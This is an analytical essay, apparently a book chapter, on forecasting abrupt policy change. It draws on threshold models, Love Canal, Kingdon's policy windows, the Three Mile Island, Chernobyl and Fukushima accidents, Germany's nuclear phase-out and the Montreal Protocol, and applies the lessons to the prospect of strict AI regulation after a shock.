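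Forecasting isn't necessarily hopeless even where one person can decide the outcome. Granovetter considered a city whose residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, in which crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%. In 51% of cases, the trouble never gets past one person. A forecaster who knew the city's thresholds but not who would turn up couldn't tell which crowds would riot, but could accurately predict that 51% over many crowds. Kuran's argument rules out confident predictions of a date, but it rules out useful probabilities only if nobody can estimate the spread of thresholds either.

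### Tipping in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the models by setting the thresholds themselves. For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (*Science*, 2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people into ten online groups. Pairs of players looked at a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it, earning a little money if the names matched. After a few rounds with changing partners, every group settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who insisted on a different name, and varied their share of the group from about 15% to 35%.

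Their model had predicted a tipping point at about 25%. The confederates failed to change the name when they were below that share, and won over most of the group when they were at or above it. In one trial, a single person made the difference between failure and success. The 25% prediction is specific to this game, since the tipping point depends on how many past rounds the players take into account. The players also had no reason to prefer the old name, whereas a ban has opponents with money at stake.

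The experiments in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, *PNAS*, 2021) were closer to politics. Participants lost money if they acted differently from others, while the benefit of abandoning the group's norm gradually grew. In 96% of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon a norm that had become harmful. Many groups stayed stuck with the harmful norm, even when participants chose how heavily to penalize nonconformity. Helping everyone see the benefits of change got most groups to switch.

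This is strong evidence against the idea that tipping is unpredictable in principle. But the experimenters knew what everyone stood to gain because they had set the payments. The 96% figure shows how well the model works with good inputs, and the main difficulty in forecasting a law is getting those inputs.

### When talk changes the beliefs: Love Canal

The hidden views discussed so far existed before anyone voiced them, but public talk can also create views. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Each alarmed statement makes the next person more likely to believe in the danger. Others join in to protect their reputations, whatever they believe, and the two effects together make an availability cascade. Millions of people reacting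 independently to a plane crash would not be a cascade, because a cascade requires people to influence one another.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste there between 1942 and 1953, then sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. In June 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, noticed frightening newspaper stories, went door to door and built a protest movement. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and Governor Hugh Carey, in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

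Within days some scientists were signaling that officials had overstated the danger, but this made little difference. Anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked accusations of joining a cover-up. In early 1980 Carey appointed an expert panel, which endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this also made little difference. In May *The New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked study that had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Reviewers later rejected the study as flawed. Residents took two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Polls found that 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. By the end of the year, Congress had passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years.

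Kuran and Sunstein treat the episode as an expensive mistake about a minor risk. That may be too confident, since Austin and colleagues reported in 2011 that women who had lived in the area had more premature births than other women in upstate New York. The panel's reassuring findings did little to slow the law, which matters more for forecasting. Someone who read the science in early 1980, judged it weak and therefore predicted that Superfund would not pass would have been wrong.

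Superfund was also less surprising than it looks. The Environmental Protection Agency was already drafting a hazardous waste law before the headlines of 1978, so the idea was no longer fringe. News coverage, polls and relocation orders were all public. An availability cascade is much easier to observe than hidden dissent. It is hard to tell how many officials have doubts, because those who keep quiet look just like those who agree.

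A cascade may also end without a new law. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. The Environmental Protection Agency's figure was one in 111,000, but schools had already taken apples off the menu. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market within the year. A forecast of a new statute would have been wrong, even though public alarm drove the chemical out of use.

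Public demand may not shrink when the estimated risk does. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people read a vivid account of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. They would pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger.

### From a crowd to a legislature

A legislature is in most ways easier to forecast than a crowd. It has a few hundred members, whose names and voting records are public, and a rule needs only a majority to pass. Party whips, the members who count votes for their leaders, ask colleagues directly how they will vote, and so do journalists and lobbyists.

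Members also differ in influence, and the influential ones are well known. Suppose a ban needs 51 votes out of 100. Thirty members support it openly, ten more will do whatever their party leader does, twenty-five will join once forty others have, and thirty-five will never vote for it. Support stays at 30 unless the leader endorses the ban, which raises it to 40, brings in the twenty-five, and passes the ban with 65 votes. A forecaster who has interviewed the members can skip most of the modeling and concentrate on the chance that the leader will endorse the ban.

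A jump of this kind happened in the US House of Representatives in November 2025, when it voted 427 to 1 to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Republican leaders had resisted a vote for months, and only four Republicans had signed the petition that forced one. President Trump dropped his opposition two days before the vote. We can't tell from the result how many Republicans had wanted the files released all along and how many just followed Trump, since people can feign support as well as opposition. But anyone could watch the petition approach the 218 signatures it needed.

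The tools for uncovering hidden views work less well on legislators than on the public. Even if all 435 members of the House took part in a list experiment, the margin of error would be around 19 percentage points, assuming their answers typically varied by about one item. Private interviews are more precise, but a member who is afraid of the party leader may not tell an interviewer the truth either. Much legislative work also happens in committees of a few dozen people or fewer. Macy and Evtushenko's results for groups of ten suggest that a committee's decisions depend heavily on who its members are, so polling politicians in general is a poor substitute for knowing how each committee member will vote.

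Legislators can also misjudge the public, and interviewing them would not correct this form of pluralistic ignorance. For *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?* (2024), Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. A majority thought voters were more right-wing than those voters really were, as earlier research had found among American politicians. Diplomats seem to make similar mistakes. In 2025 University of Oxford researchers reported that delegates to the UN Environment Assembly guessed that 37% of people worldwide would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, whereas 69% had said they would in a survey covering 125 countries.

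Saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to paying, so the share who would actually pay is probably below 69%. But politicians who underestimate support for a rule will hold back from proposing it, and a well-publicized poll or a surprising election result could change their minds quickly. A forecaster who asks politicians what voters will accept should therefore check the answer against what voters say.

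## Shocks and policy windows: three nuclear accidents

Politicians who misjudge what voters will accept may not find out until something goes wrong. Within days, a disaster can change what a government is willing to do, but many disasters lead to no new law. John Kingdon, who coined the term "policy window", offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transportation policy.

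### Kingdon's three streams

In Kingdon's model, three kinds of activity, which he called streams, go on in and around a government at the same time, largely independently of one another.

- In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, because of statistics, complaints about an existing program or a disaster.
- In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and discard the ones that look unworkable or too expensive.
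- In the politics stream, elections, pressure groups and the public mood make officials more or less willing to act.

A policy window opens when all three are favorable at once. Even then, someone has to present the proposal as the answer to the problem. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They may be ministers, lobbyists or academics who have promoted the same idea for years. They usually need a proposal ready before the window opens, because attention fades before a new law can be drafted.

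An example with invented numbers shows why the draft matters so much. Suppose that over two years there is a 30% chance that officials see a problem as urgent, a 50% chance that a workable proposal exists, a 20% chance that the politics are favorable and an 80% chance that someone capable pushes the proposal. If these are independent, the chance of all four is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 2.4%. A disaster that made officials certain to see the problem as urgent and raised the chance of favorable politics to 50% would increase the chance of all four to 20%. But if the chance of a workable proposal were only 5%, the chance of all four after the same disaster would be 2%.

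An issue can also reach the agenda without leading to a law. In *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, Signé (2026) describes a later version of the model that separates an agenda window, which produces a proposal, from a decision window, in which party numbers and vetoes determine whether it passes. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge a more basic complaint in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, which is that researchers use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean. After a law passes, it is easy to say that the politics must have been favorable, so a forecaster using the model has to decide beforehand what would count as favorable, such as a poll lead of a certain size.

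### Windows on a schedule

Some policy windows open on known dates, such as elections or the renewal of a law, while others open after unpredictable events such as airliner crashes. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, found four types of window in Kingdon's work.

| Type of window | What opens it | How much warning a forecaster is likely to get |
|---|---|---|
| Routine political | An election, a budget, an expiring law | Often years |
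| Discretionary political | A leader's own decision to raise an issue | Perhaps a speech or a manifesto |
| Spillover problem | A related issue that is already on the agenda | Some, once the related issue is prominent |
| Random problem | An accident or crisis | Almost none |

Howlett then counted how often Canadian parliamentarians mentioned six issues between 1977 and 1992, including nuclear power, acid rain and capital punishment. Mentions of all six followed fairly regular cycles, rather than the random rises and falls expected if surprises drove the agenda. The cycles for nuclear power lasted four and six months. Cycles that short may mostly reflect the parliamentary calendar, and mentioning an issue is very different from legislating on it. Still, the result is a reason to check election dates before trying to predict the next crisis.

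### What disasters do to the agenda

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a plane crash to a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined it precisely enough to study. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues quote his definition in *During Disaster* (2021): a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, causes harm or reveals possible future harm, affects or could affect mainly a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. DeLeo and colleagues think COVID-19 doesn't qualify because it unfolded over months and experts had expected a pandemic.

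Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know in advance how much attention one will get. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it examined changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. New laws follow much less reliably. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to mobilize people on the scale that usually accompanies a change in the agenda. They also cite research suggesting that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a one-off event.

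The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get at least as much attention but seldom change policy much. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) describes how people blamed the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School on guns, video games, bad parenting and much else. Congress passed harsher penalties and more funding for school security, which were among the few measures it could easily enact.

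None of this provides a base rate. "Many disasters fail" would be true whether the success rate was 10% or 40%, and a forecaster would have to count the disasters to find out which is closer.

### The ideas that are lying around

Milton Friedman's remark about the politically impossible becoming inevitable comes from a passage in the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. The passage begins with a stronger claim: "Only a crisis—actual or perceived—produces real change." Friedman wrote that what people do in the crisis then depends on "the ideas that are lying around".

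The essay *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* says that officials in Washington will happily listen to a radical proposal but wait for a crisis before acting on it. Its examples include the Patriot Act, which Congress passed the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the 2008 bank rescue, which passed three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed. The claim that only a crisis produces radical change is too strong, however. One commenter objects that the Trump administration has made many radical changes without any immediate crisis, and Germany's 1999 citizenship law followed a change of government.

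The claim about ideas lying around has better support. According to Birkland, the American right had wanted many, and perhaps most, of the Patriot Act's provisions for years. The act also passed well before the commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004. On September 12, 2001, a forecaster would have learned more about the coming law from old draft bills than from what was then known about the hijackers.

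### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Nuclear power offers a fairly clean test of these ideas, because the same technology failed badly three times in 32 years and the political results were very different.

On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure and operator errors partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. President Carter appointed a commission, whose report led to reforms in operator training, emergency planning and the federal regulator. The industry set up its own inspection body that December.

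Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants. They didn't negotiate a treaty, since no radiation had crossed a border and the failures looked like ones Americans could fix themselves.

Birkland argues that the American nuclear industry was in decline before Three Mile Island, citing Baumgartner and Jones, who found that the old policy monopoly had collapsed by 1974 and that nuclear power was by then no longer a practical option. Attributing the decline to the accident, as many people do, therefore overestimates what shocks can do. The accident's meaning was also open to argument. Because it caused no visible damage, the industry could present it as proof that its safety systems worked, and so was more willing to discuss it before Congress than oil companies were to discuss the *Exxon Valdez*.

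The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and fallout reached Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had the lawyers and engineers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Negotiators could also start from voluntary guidelines that the agency had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

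Governments adopted the two conventions within five months of Chernobyl, which is very fast for a treaty. But neither convention bans, caps, pauses or licenses anything, and neither cost the nuclear industry much. Chernobyl is evidence that a shock can quickly produce binding international rules when few governments have reason to resist them, but it is weak evidence of how fast governments would agree to a strict technology control.

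### Fukushima and the German reversal

The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but internationally it produced only a non-binding action plan. Far less radiation reached other countries, and the two conventions that Chernobyl had shown were needed already existed.

The Fukushima accident led Germany, 9,000 kilometers away, to end nuclear power. Germany had already agreed to a phase-out once before. In June 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens signed an agreement with the operators on a gradual exit, as Money.pl's Polish article *Niemcy popełniły błąd* ("Germany made a mistake", 2026) recounts. Parliament made the agreement law the next year.

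According to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout*, the conservative leader Angela Merkel attacked the phase-out and in 2006, as chancellor, called it "absurd" to close safe plants that emitted no carbon dioxide. She won the 2009 election promising to keep the plants open longer. In the autumn of 2010, her new coalition extended their lives by an average of 12 years.

The tsunami struck Fukushima on March 11, 2011. On March 14, German Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension of the operating lives of Germany's nuclear plants. The next day she announced a three-month moratorium and the immediate closure of the oldest plants.

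On March 27, Merkel's Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg, where they had led the government since 1953. The Greens doubled their vote share and soon had their first state premier. *German Chancellor Angela Merkel Suffers Historic Defeat* (Baetz, 2011) described the election as in effect a referendum on the party's nuclear policy. A day later, the party's general secretary said on television that most of the seven disconnected reactors would probably stay offline (Associated Press, 2011).

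The environmental group Bellona (2011) reported that on May 30 the government accepted the findings of an expert commission Merkel had appointed in March and announced a complete phase-out. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it on June 30, 111 days after the tsunami. More than 80% of members voted in favor, and Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back* notes that the Left Party objected only because it wanted a faster phase-out. Eight of the country's 17 reactors closed for good, and the rest were to follow by 2022.

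### What a forecaster could have read beforehand

On March 10, 2011, early closure was a fringe policy only in the sense that the governing parties had just legislated against it. The main opposition parties supported the phase-out and had passed it when they were in power. A policy that nobody in power supports is much closer to becoming law if a previous government enacted it.

The earlier law also supplied the ready proposal that Kingdon's model requires. World Nuclear News' *Last decade of German nuclear power* reports that the new end date of 2022 was the same as under previous governments' plans. Merkel could adopt a timetable that officials and companies had worked with for years.

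Polls were a weaker sign that the policy would change. Most Germans opposed nuclear power, and many had distrusted it since Chernobyl, but Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives anyway, only months before public opposition seemed to end that policy.

The state election, scheduled well before the accident, probably explains part of the difference. Baden-Württemberg had four operating reactors, and in late 2010 its government had agreed to buy a large stake in EnBW, the utility that ran them, as World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state* reported. In the days after the tsunami, more than 40,000 people protesting the extension formed a 45-kilometer human chain from Stuttgart, the state capital, to a nearby nuclear plant, according to DW's *Germany's nuclear phaseout explained*. Voters who disliked nuclear power also had an obvious party to vote for, the Greens, who had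 polled at around 20% nationally in late 2010, about twice their share in the 2009 election.

The moratorium came almost two weeks before the defeat, so the defeat can't have caused it, though fear of defeat might have. Merkel, a physicist by training, may also have sincerely changed her mind about the risk, and the timing doesn't show which mattered more. The difference matters little to a forecaster, since either motive was a reason to expect closure once the moratorium began. The moratorium also ran out in mid-June, so the government had set itself a deadline for a permanent decision.

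No one could have predicted the tsunami from any of the signs. In January 2011 a forecaster would have known of two serious reactor accidents in the previous 32 years, a rate of about 6% a year. If the forecaster thought another accident would give Germany a 50% chance of restoring the phase-out, the chance of an accident leading to restoration by the end of 2012 would be about 6%. But the Social Democrats and Greens could also restore their old law if they won the federal election due in 2013. If the forecaster gave that a 35% chance, the total chance of restoration by the end of 2014 would be a little over 40%. The accident brought forward a restoration that was already quite likely to happen eventually.

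### Countries that kept their reactors

France kept its reactors after Fukushima. Nuclear power supplied about three quarters of its electricity at the time, compared with less than a quarter of Germany's, so closing the reactors would have cost France far more. In 2012, American regulators approved new reactors for the first time in more than thirty years.

In September 2012 the government of Japan, where the accident happened, announced that it aimed to end nuclear power by the 2030s. Three months later it lost an election to the Liberal Democrats, who dropped the goal, and reactors began to restart in 2015. A forecaster who looked only at the size of the shock would have expected Japan, rather than Germany, to give up nuclear power, because the problem was more visible there. But Japan had no earlier phase-out law to restore, and the election brought in the party that had built up the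 industry.

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Energy companies had sued over the 2011 decision, and they and the government took almost ten years to agree on about €2.4 billion in damages.

Many people now regard the phase-out as a mistake. In March 2026 the far-right party AfD proposed restarting the plants, while veterans of the anti-nuclear movement firmly opposed this, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026). In June a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the government that a restart was feasible and sensible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). The managers are not neutral, but Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported in November that experts were also calling for a new energy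 policy that includes nuclear power. Money.pl describes the phase-out as both regretted and irreversible. A law passed in 111 days can evidently outlast the public mood that produced it, especially when the plants it closes are then dismantled.

### When shocks lead to international agreements

An online analysis written for people who work on AI governance compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and asks why some shocks led to international agreements and others did not. It concludes that agreements are more likely when five conditions already hold:

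1. An existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The major governments' interests are aligned.
5. A technical or legal solution is ready to use.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. At Three Mile Island, the harm stayed in one country. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments argued about the virus's origin and competed for vaccines.

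The analysis relies on case studies, chosen because they are well documented, come up often in debates about AI and had different outcomes. It describes the conditions as overlapping, and as a rough map rather than a predictive model. That caution is justified, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and four main cases can't show which conditions are necessary. It is also hard to judge whether governments' interests were "aligned" before a treaty without being influenced by knowing that they signed it. The conditions apply only to international agreements, so they don't cover national decisions such as Germany's phase-out, which passed although the accident had done the country no physical harm.

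Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) used desk research and interviews to study three other crises for *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the London think tank Chatham House. They argue that the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked because all the major economies suffered at once, the causes were well understood, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. They treat COVID-19 as a warning because it was large enough to force cooperation but produced little that lasted.

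Their third case is WannaCry, a piece of ransomware that locked files and demanded payment in bitcoin. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. In Britain it disrupted over a third of the National Health Service's trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals, and cost the service £92 million. A researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it.

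After WannaCry, Britain centralized its response to cyber crises. Little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. They argue that the attack made it clear that hospitals are off-limits to state hackers, but the relevant UN norms date from 2015, so governments mostly reaffirmed what they had already said. WannaCry looks like a smaller Three Mile Island, in that it led to useful domestic reforms but little change abroad and no strict controls anywhere.

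### Waiting for a wake-up call

Some people who want strict rules on AI expect a shock to make those rules possible. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks it is unwise to count on one. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht compares these people to the French defense planners of the 1930s, who took German rearmament seriously and responded with a line of forts that the German army went around.

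Leicht first questions whether a suitable shock will come. Safeguards may stop small misuses of AI and leave only the rare, very large ones. Near misses seldom make headlines, and job losses may build up too slowly for any one month to count as a crisis.

If a shock comes, people may not connect it with AI. A cyberattack that used AI could look like the work of unusually good hackers, and investigators might take years to trace an engineered pathogen. By then the policy window would have closed. People might also draw a lesson that supports someone else's proposal. A deepfake that caused a stock market panic would lead to rules on deepfakes, and mass layoffs would bring in unions and employers instead of AI safety advocates. Leicht adds that the first shock probably matters most, because politicians take their positions then and are already committed to them when later shocks come.

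The three nuclear accidents are evidence against the last point. Chernobyl came seven years after Three Mile Island and had a much larger effect on international rules, and Fukushima led Merkel to reverse a position she had held for years. This fits the research suggesting that policy windows open as experience accumulates.

Delay in establishing what caused an event is also less of an obstacle to legislation than Leicht suggests. Congress passed the Patriot Act long before the official inquiry into the September 11 attacks reported, and it passed the Superfund law despite weak evidence of harm at Love Canal. Germany legislated a nuclear phase-out after Fukushima, although its own reactors faced no tsunamis. Legislators often act on what an event seems to mean, so a shock that people only suspect AI of causing might be enough to prompt legislation.

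But this reply strengthens Leicht's worry about the wrong proposal, because lawmakers who act before they understand the cause will probably choose whatever draft seems closest to the headlines. Wilkinson and colleagues have the most practical answer, which is to prepare before the crisis. They recommend draft agreements in separate modules that governments can match to the crisis, public AI institutes with the authority to investigate it, and better access to the information that AI companies hold. Leicht similarly recommends investing in ways to trace harms back to AI, and building alliances with groups that work on other AI harms. Forecasters can check before a crisis whether anyone has done these things, and use that in their forecasts.

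Leicht's argument also shows how a conditional forecast can go wrong. Suppose that there is a 40% chance of a serious AI-related disaster within three years, and that a strict control would have a 20% chance of passing if the public blamed AI. Multiplying the two gives 8%. But if there is only a 50% chance that people would blame AI while the window was open, and almost no chance of a strict control otherwise, the figure falls to about 4%.

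## Industry breaking ranks: the ozone treaty

The ozone treaty also followed an alarming discovery, but governments took more than two years to act on it, and scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone loss when the treaty was ready to sign. A better sign for forecasters was a leading firm breaking ranks, which means publicly accepting a binding limit on its own product after years of opposing one. DuPont, the world's largest maker of the ozone-depleting chemicals, did so in September 1986, a year before the signing.

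### From spray cans to Antarctica

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable gases that don't burn or poison people. From the 1930s, manufacturers put them in refrigerators, and later in spray cans, foam and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability was a danger. CFCs neither break down nor wash out in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

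Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer.

This was only a hypothesis, and DuPont urged Congress to wait two or three years for better research. The company also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). A spokesman warned that CFC-related businesses contributed $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people.

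Consumers turned away from CFC sprays before the research was complete. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other large brands followed. Benedick (2001), in *Science, Policy, and Environment in the 21st Century*, recalled that the American market for CFC sprays collapsed before regulation arrived. The federal government banned most of these sprays in 1978. A year earlier, Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power to regulate anything it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer, and that power became very important ten years later.

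Pressure for further controls then faded. In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer, the EPA proposed to extend its rules to other uses and eventually ban the chemicals. Producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to fight the proposal, but they had little need to, because the press had lost interest, the incoming Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the academy cut its estimate to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

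In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognized ozone depletion as a global problem (WMO 2025) but set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted other governments to join them in banning CFC sprays, while the European Community offered a cap on production capacity that its companies could meet without cutting production. The governments agreed to resume talks on binding controls, with a target date of 1987.

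Two months later, British scientists reported that early-spring ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower than it had been in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result. American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because, according to Benedick, their software rejected readings so far below the models' predictions. Chlorine levels over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect on ozone before the sudden collapse, so nobody could have extrapolated the hole from earlier measurements.

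The ozone hole frightened people more than a declining average had. In the spring of 1986 David Doniger, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump". But most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might have natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no clear loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels.

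Formal talks opened in December 1986. On September 16, 1987, two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC production and consumption in industrialized countries at 1986 levels, then cut them first by 20% and later to half the 1986 level by the end of the century.

### What people expected at the time

Benedick's memory of the long odds needs support from documents written before anyone knew the outcome. Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial writer on a fellowship at the White House, wrote one such memo in February 1987, days before a round of talks in Vienna. He had "serious doubts" about the leadership of the State Department and the EPA, which wanted an eventual 95% cut in CFCs. Gigot favored a freeze, and asked whether the Reagan administration had ever decided that the science justified more. He added that the administration could find itself "allied with Germany's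 Green Party".

European producers were even further from accepting deep cuts. In a 1987 paper, their technical committee accepted a global limit only if it left room for some growth in output. The European Community's negotiators took a similar view, and Benedick recalled seeing an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

These documents are good evidence that powerful people opposed strong controls, but weaker evidence that informed observers thought such controls were impossible, because Gigot was arguing about what the administration should do and the European companies were bargaining. By mid-1986, two industry insiders, Joe Steed, an environmental manager in DuPont's CFC division, and Kevin Fay, the director of the industry alliance, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted to prevent them. A forecaster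 who asked only diplomats about the treaty would have missed their view.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont had about half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, but the business was no longer very profitable. The loss of the spray can market had left American producers with idle plants. Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to offer its largest customers big discounts.

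By the late 1970s, DuPont's chemists had identified several possible substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, and Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that they "could never hope to compete" on price. Nobody would pay that much while CFCs were still on sale, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes.

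That market looked attractive because few companies could make the substitutes, which required sophisticated chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars. In an invented example, a firm makes 100 tons of CFCs for $950 a ton and sells them for $1,000 a ton, for a profit of $5,000. If a ban halves the market, and the firm instead sells 50 tons of a substitute that costs $6,000 a ton to make and sells for $7,000, its profit rises to $50,000. Customers might not object much, because the gas is a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator.

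But the substitutes were also expensive in 1980, when DuPont fought regulation. The main change by 1986 was the political threat. The EPA was saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. It had the legal power to act alone, and the Natural Resources Defense Council had taken it to court for failing to do so. For American producers, a treaty would at least bind their foreign rivals too. The last time their government had acted alone, by banning sprays, they lost an estimated 20% of the global market while ICI in Britain and Atochem in France carried on selling.

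DuPont's own scientists supplied another reason. In June 1986 Steed and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the company, began reviewing the evidence. CFC use was growing again, because demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost demand from aerosol sprays. Using models like those in a large international assessment from 1985, they concluded that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

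In September 1986 the industry alliance of about 500 companies announced that it would accept international controls. DuPont waited for this announcement before making its own. European producers suspected that the Americans had secretly made a breakthrough with substitutes. Others have wondered whether expiring patents influenced DuPont, but company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the patents did not.

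### Why a defection is informative, and why it is ambiguous

A company usually knows more than outsiders do about what a rule would cost it, and its lobbyists hear what officials are planning. Suppose DuPont valued having no new rules at 10, a treaty at 5 and strict rules in the United States alone at −20. Let p be the chance that opposing a treaty leads to the American rules, and assume for simplicity that opposition would otherwise succeed:

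value of opposing = p × (−20) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 30p

Supporting the treaty is worth 5, so it's the better choice if p is above one in six. A company that would prefer no rules at all may therefore support a treaty, and its support is evidence that it takes the threat of something worse seriously. If profitable substitutes made the treaty worth 12, the company would support it whatever p was. An outsider may not be able to tell which motive is behind the support, but either should raise the forecast probability of strict controls, since the company either expects regulation or no longer wants to block it.

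A company may also accept a weak rule to head off a strong one. Much of DuPont's behavior fits this explanation. It endorsed a limit on growth but said the science did not justify an immediate reduction. It wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while the EPA wanted them replaced in ten. In 1987 it told Congress that no imminent crisis demanded unilateral regulation. As late as early March 1988, Heckert turned down three senators who asked the company to honor its old promise and stop making CFCs.

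Later that month, an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Nine days after the report, DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs completely. Company officials said science alone had driven the decision, and one testified that nobody had mentioned money all week. Maxwell and Briscoe are skeptical, because managers knew the findings would soon bring stricter rules, and DuPont's vice president for external affairs wanted the company to announce first and get most of the credit.

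A forecaster in September 1986 therefore needed to specify which rule the defection made more likely. Suppose the chance of any binding limit by the end of 1987 had been 30%, and that leading producers defect in 60% of the cases where a limit follows and 10% of the cases where none does. The overall chance of a defection is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 25%, and the chance of a limit after a defection is (0.3 × 0.6) / 0.25, or 72%. Now suppose the chance of a cut of 50% or more had been 10%, and that producers defect in 60% of those cases too. Producers also defect before milder rules, so the overall chance of a defection is still 25%, and the chance of a deep cut after one is only (0.1 × 0.6) / 0.25, or 24%. The percentages are invented, but the distinction between any limit and a strict one is real, and it applies equally when AI companies ask for rules.

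### The fight inside the Reagan administration

The United States nearly abandoned its own proposal in the spring of 1987, even after industry had changed its position, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2024). The opponents included the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and officials from the Commerce Department, the Agriculture Department and the White House budget office. They questioned the science again and resisted the second step of the cuts, from 20% to 50%. The State Department and the EPA replied that a treaty with only a 20% cut might be worse than none, because people would think governments had solved the problem.

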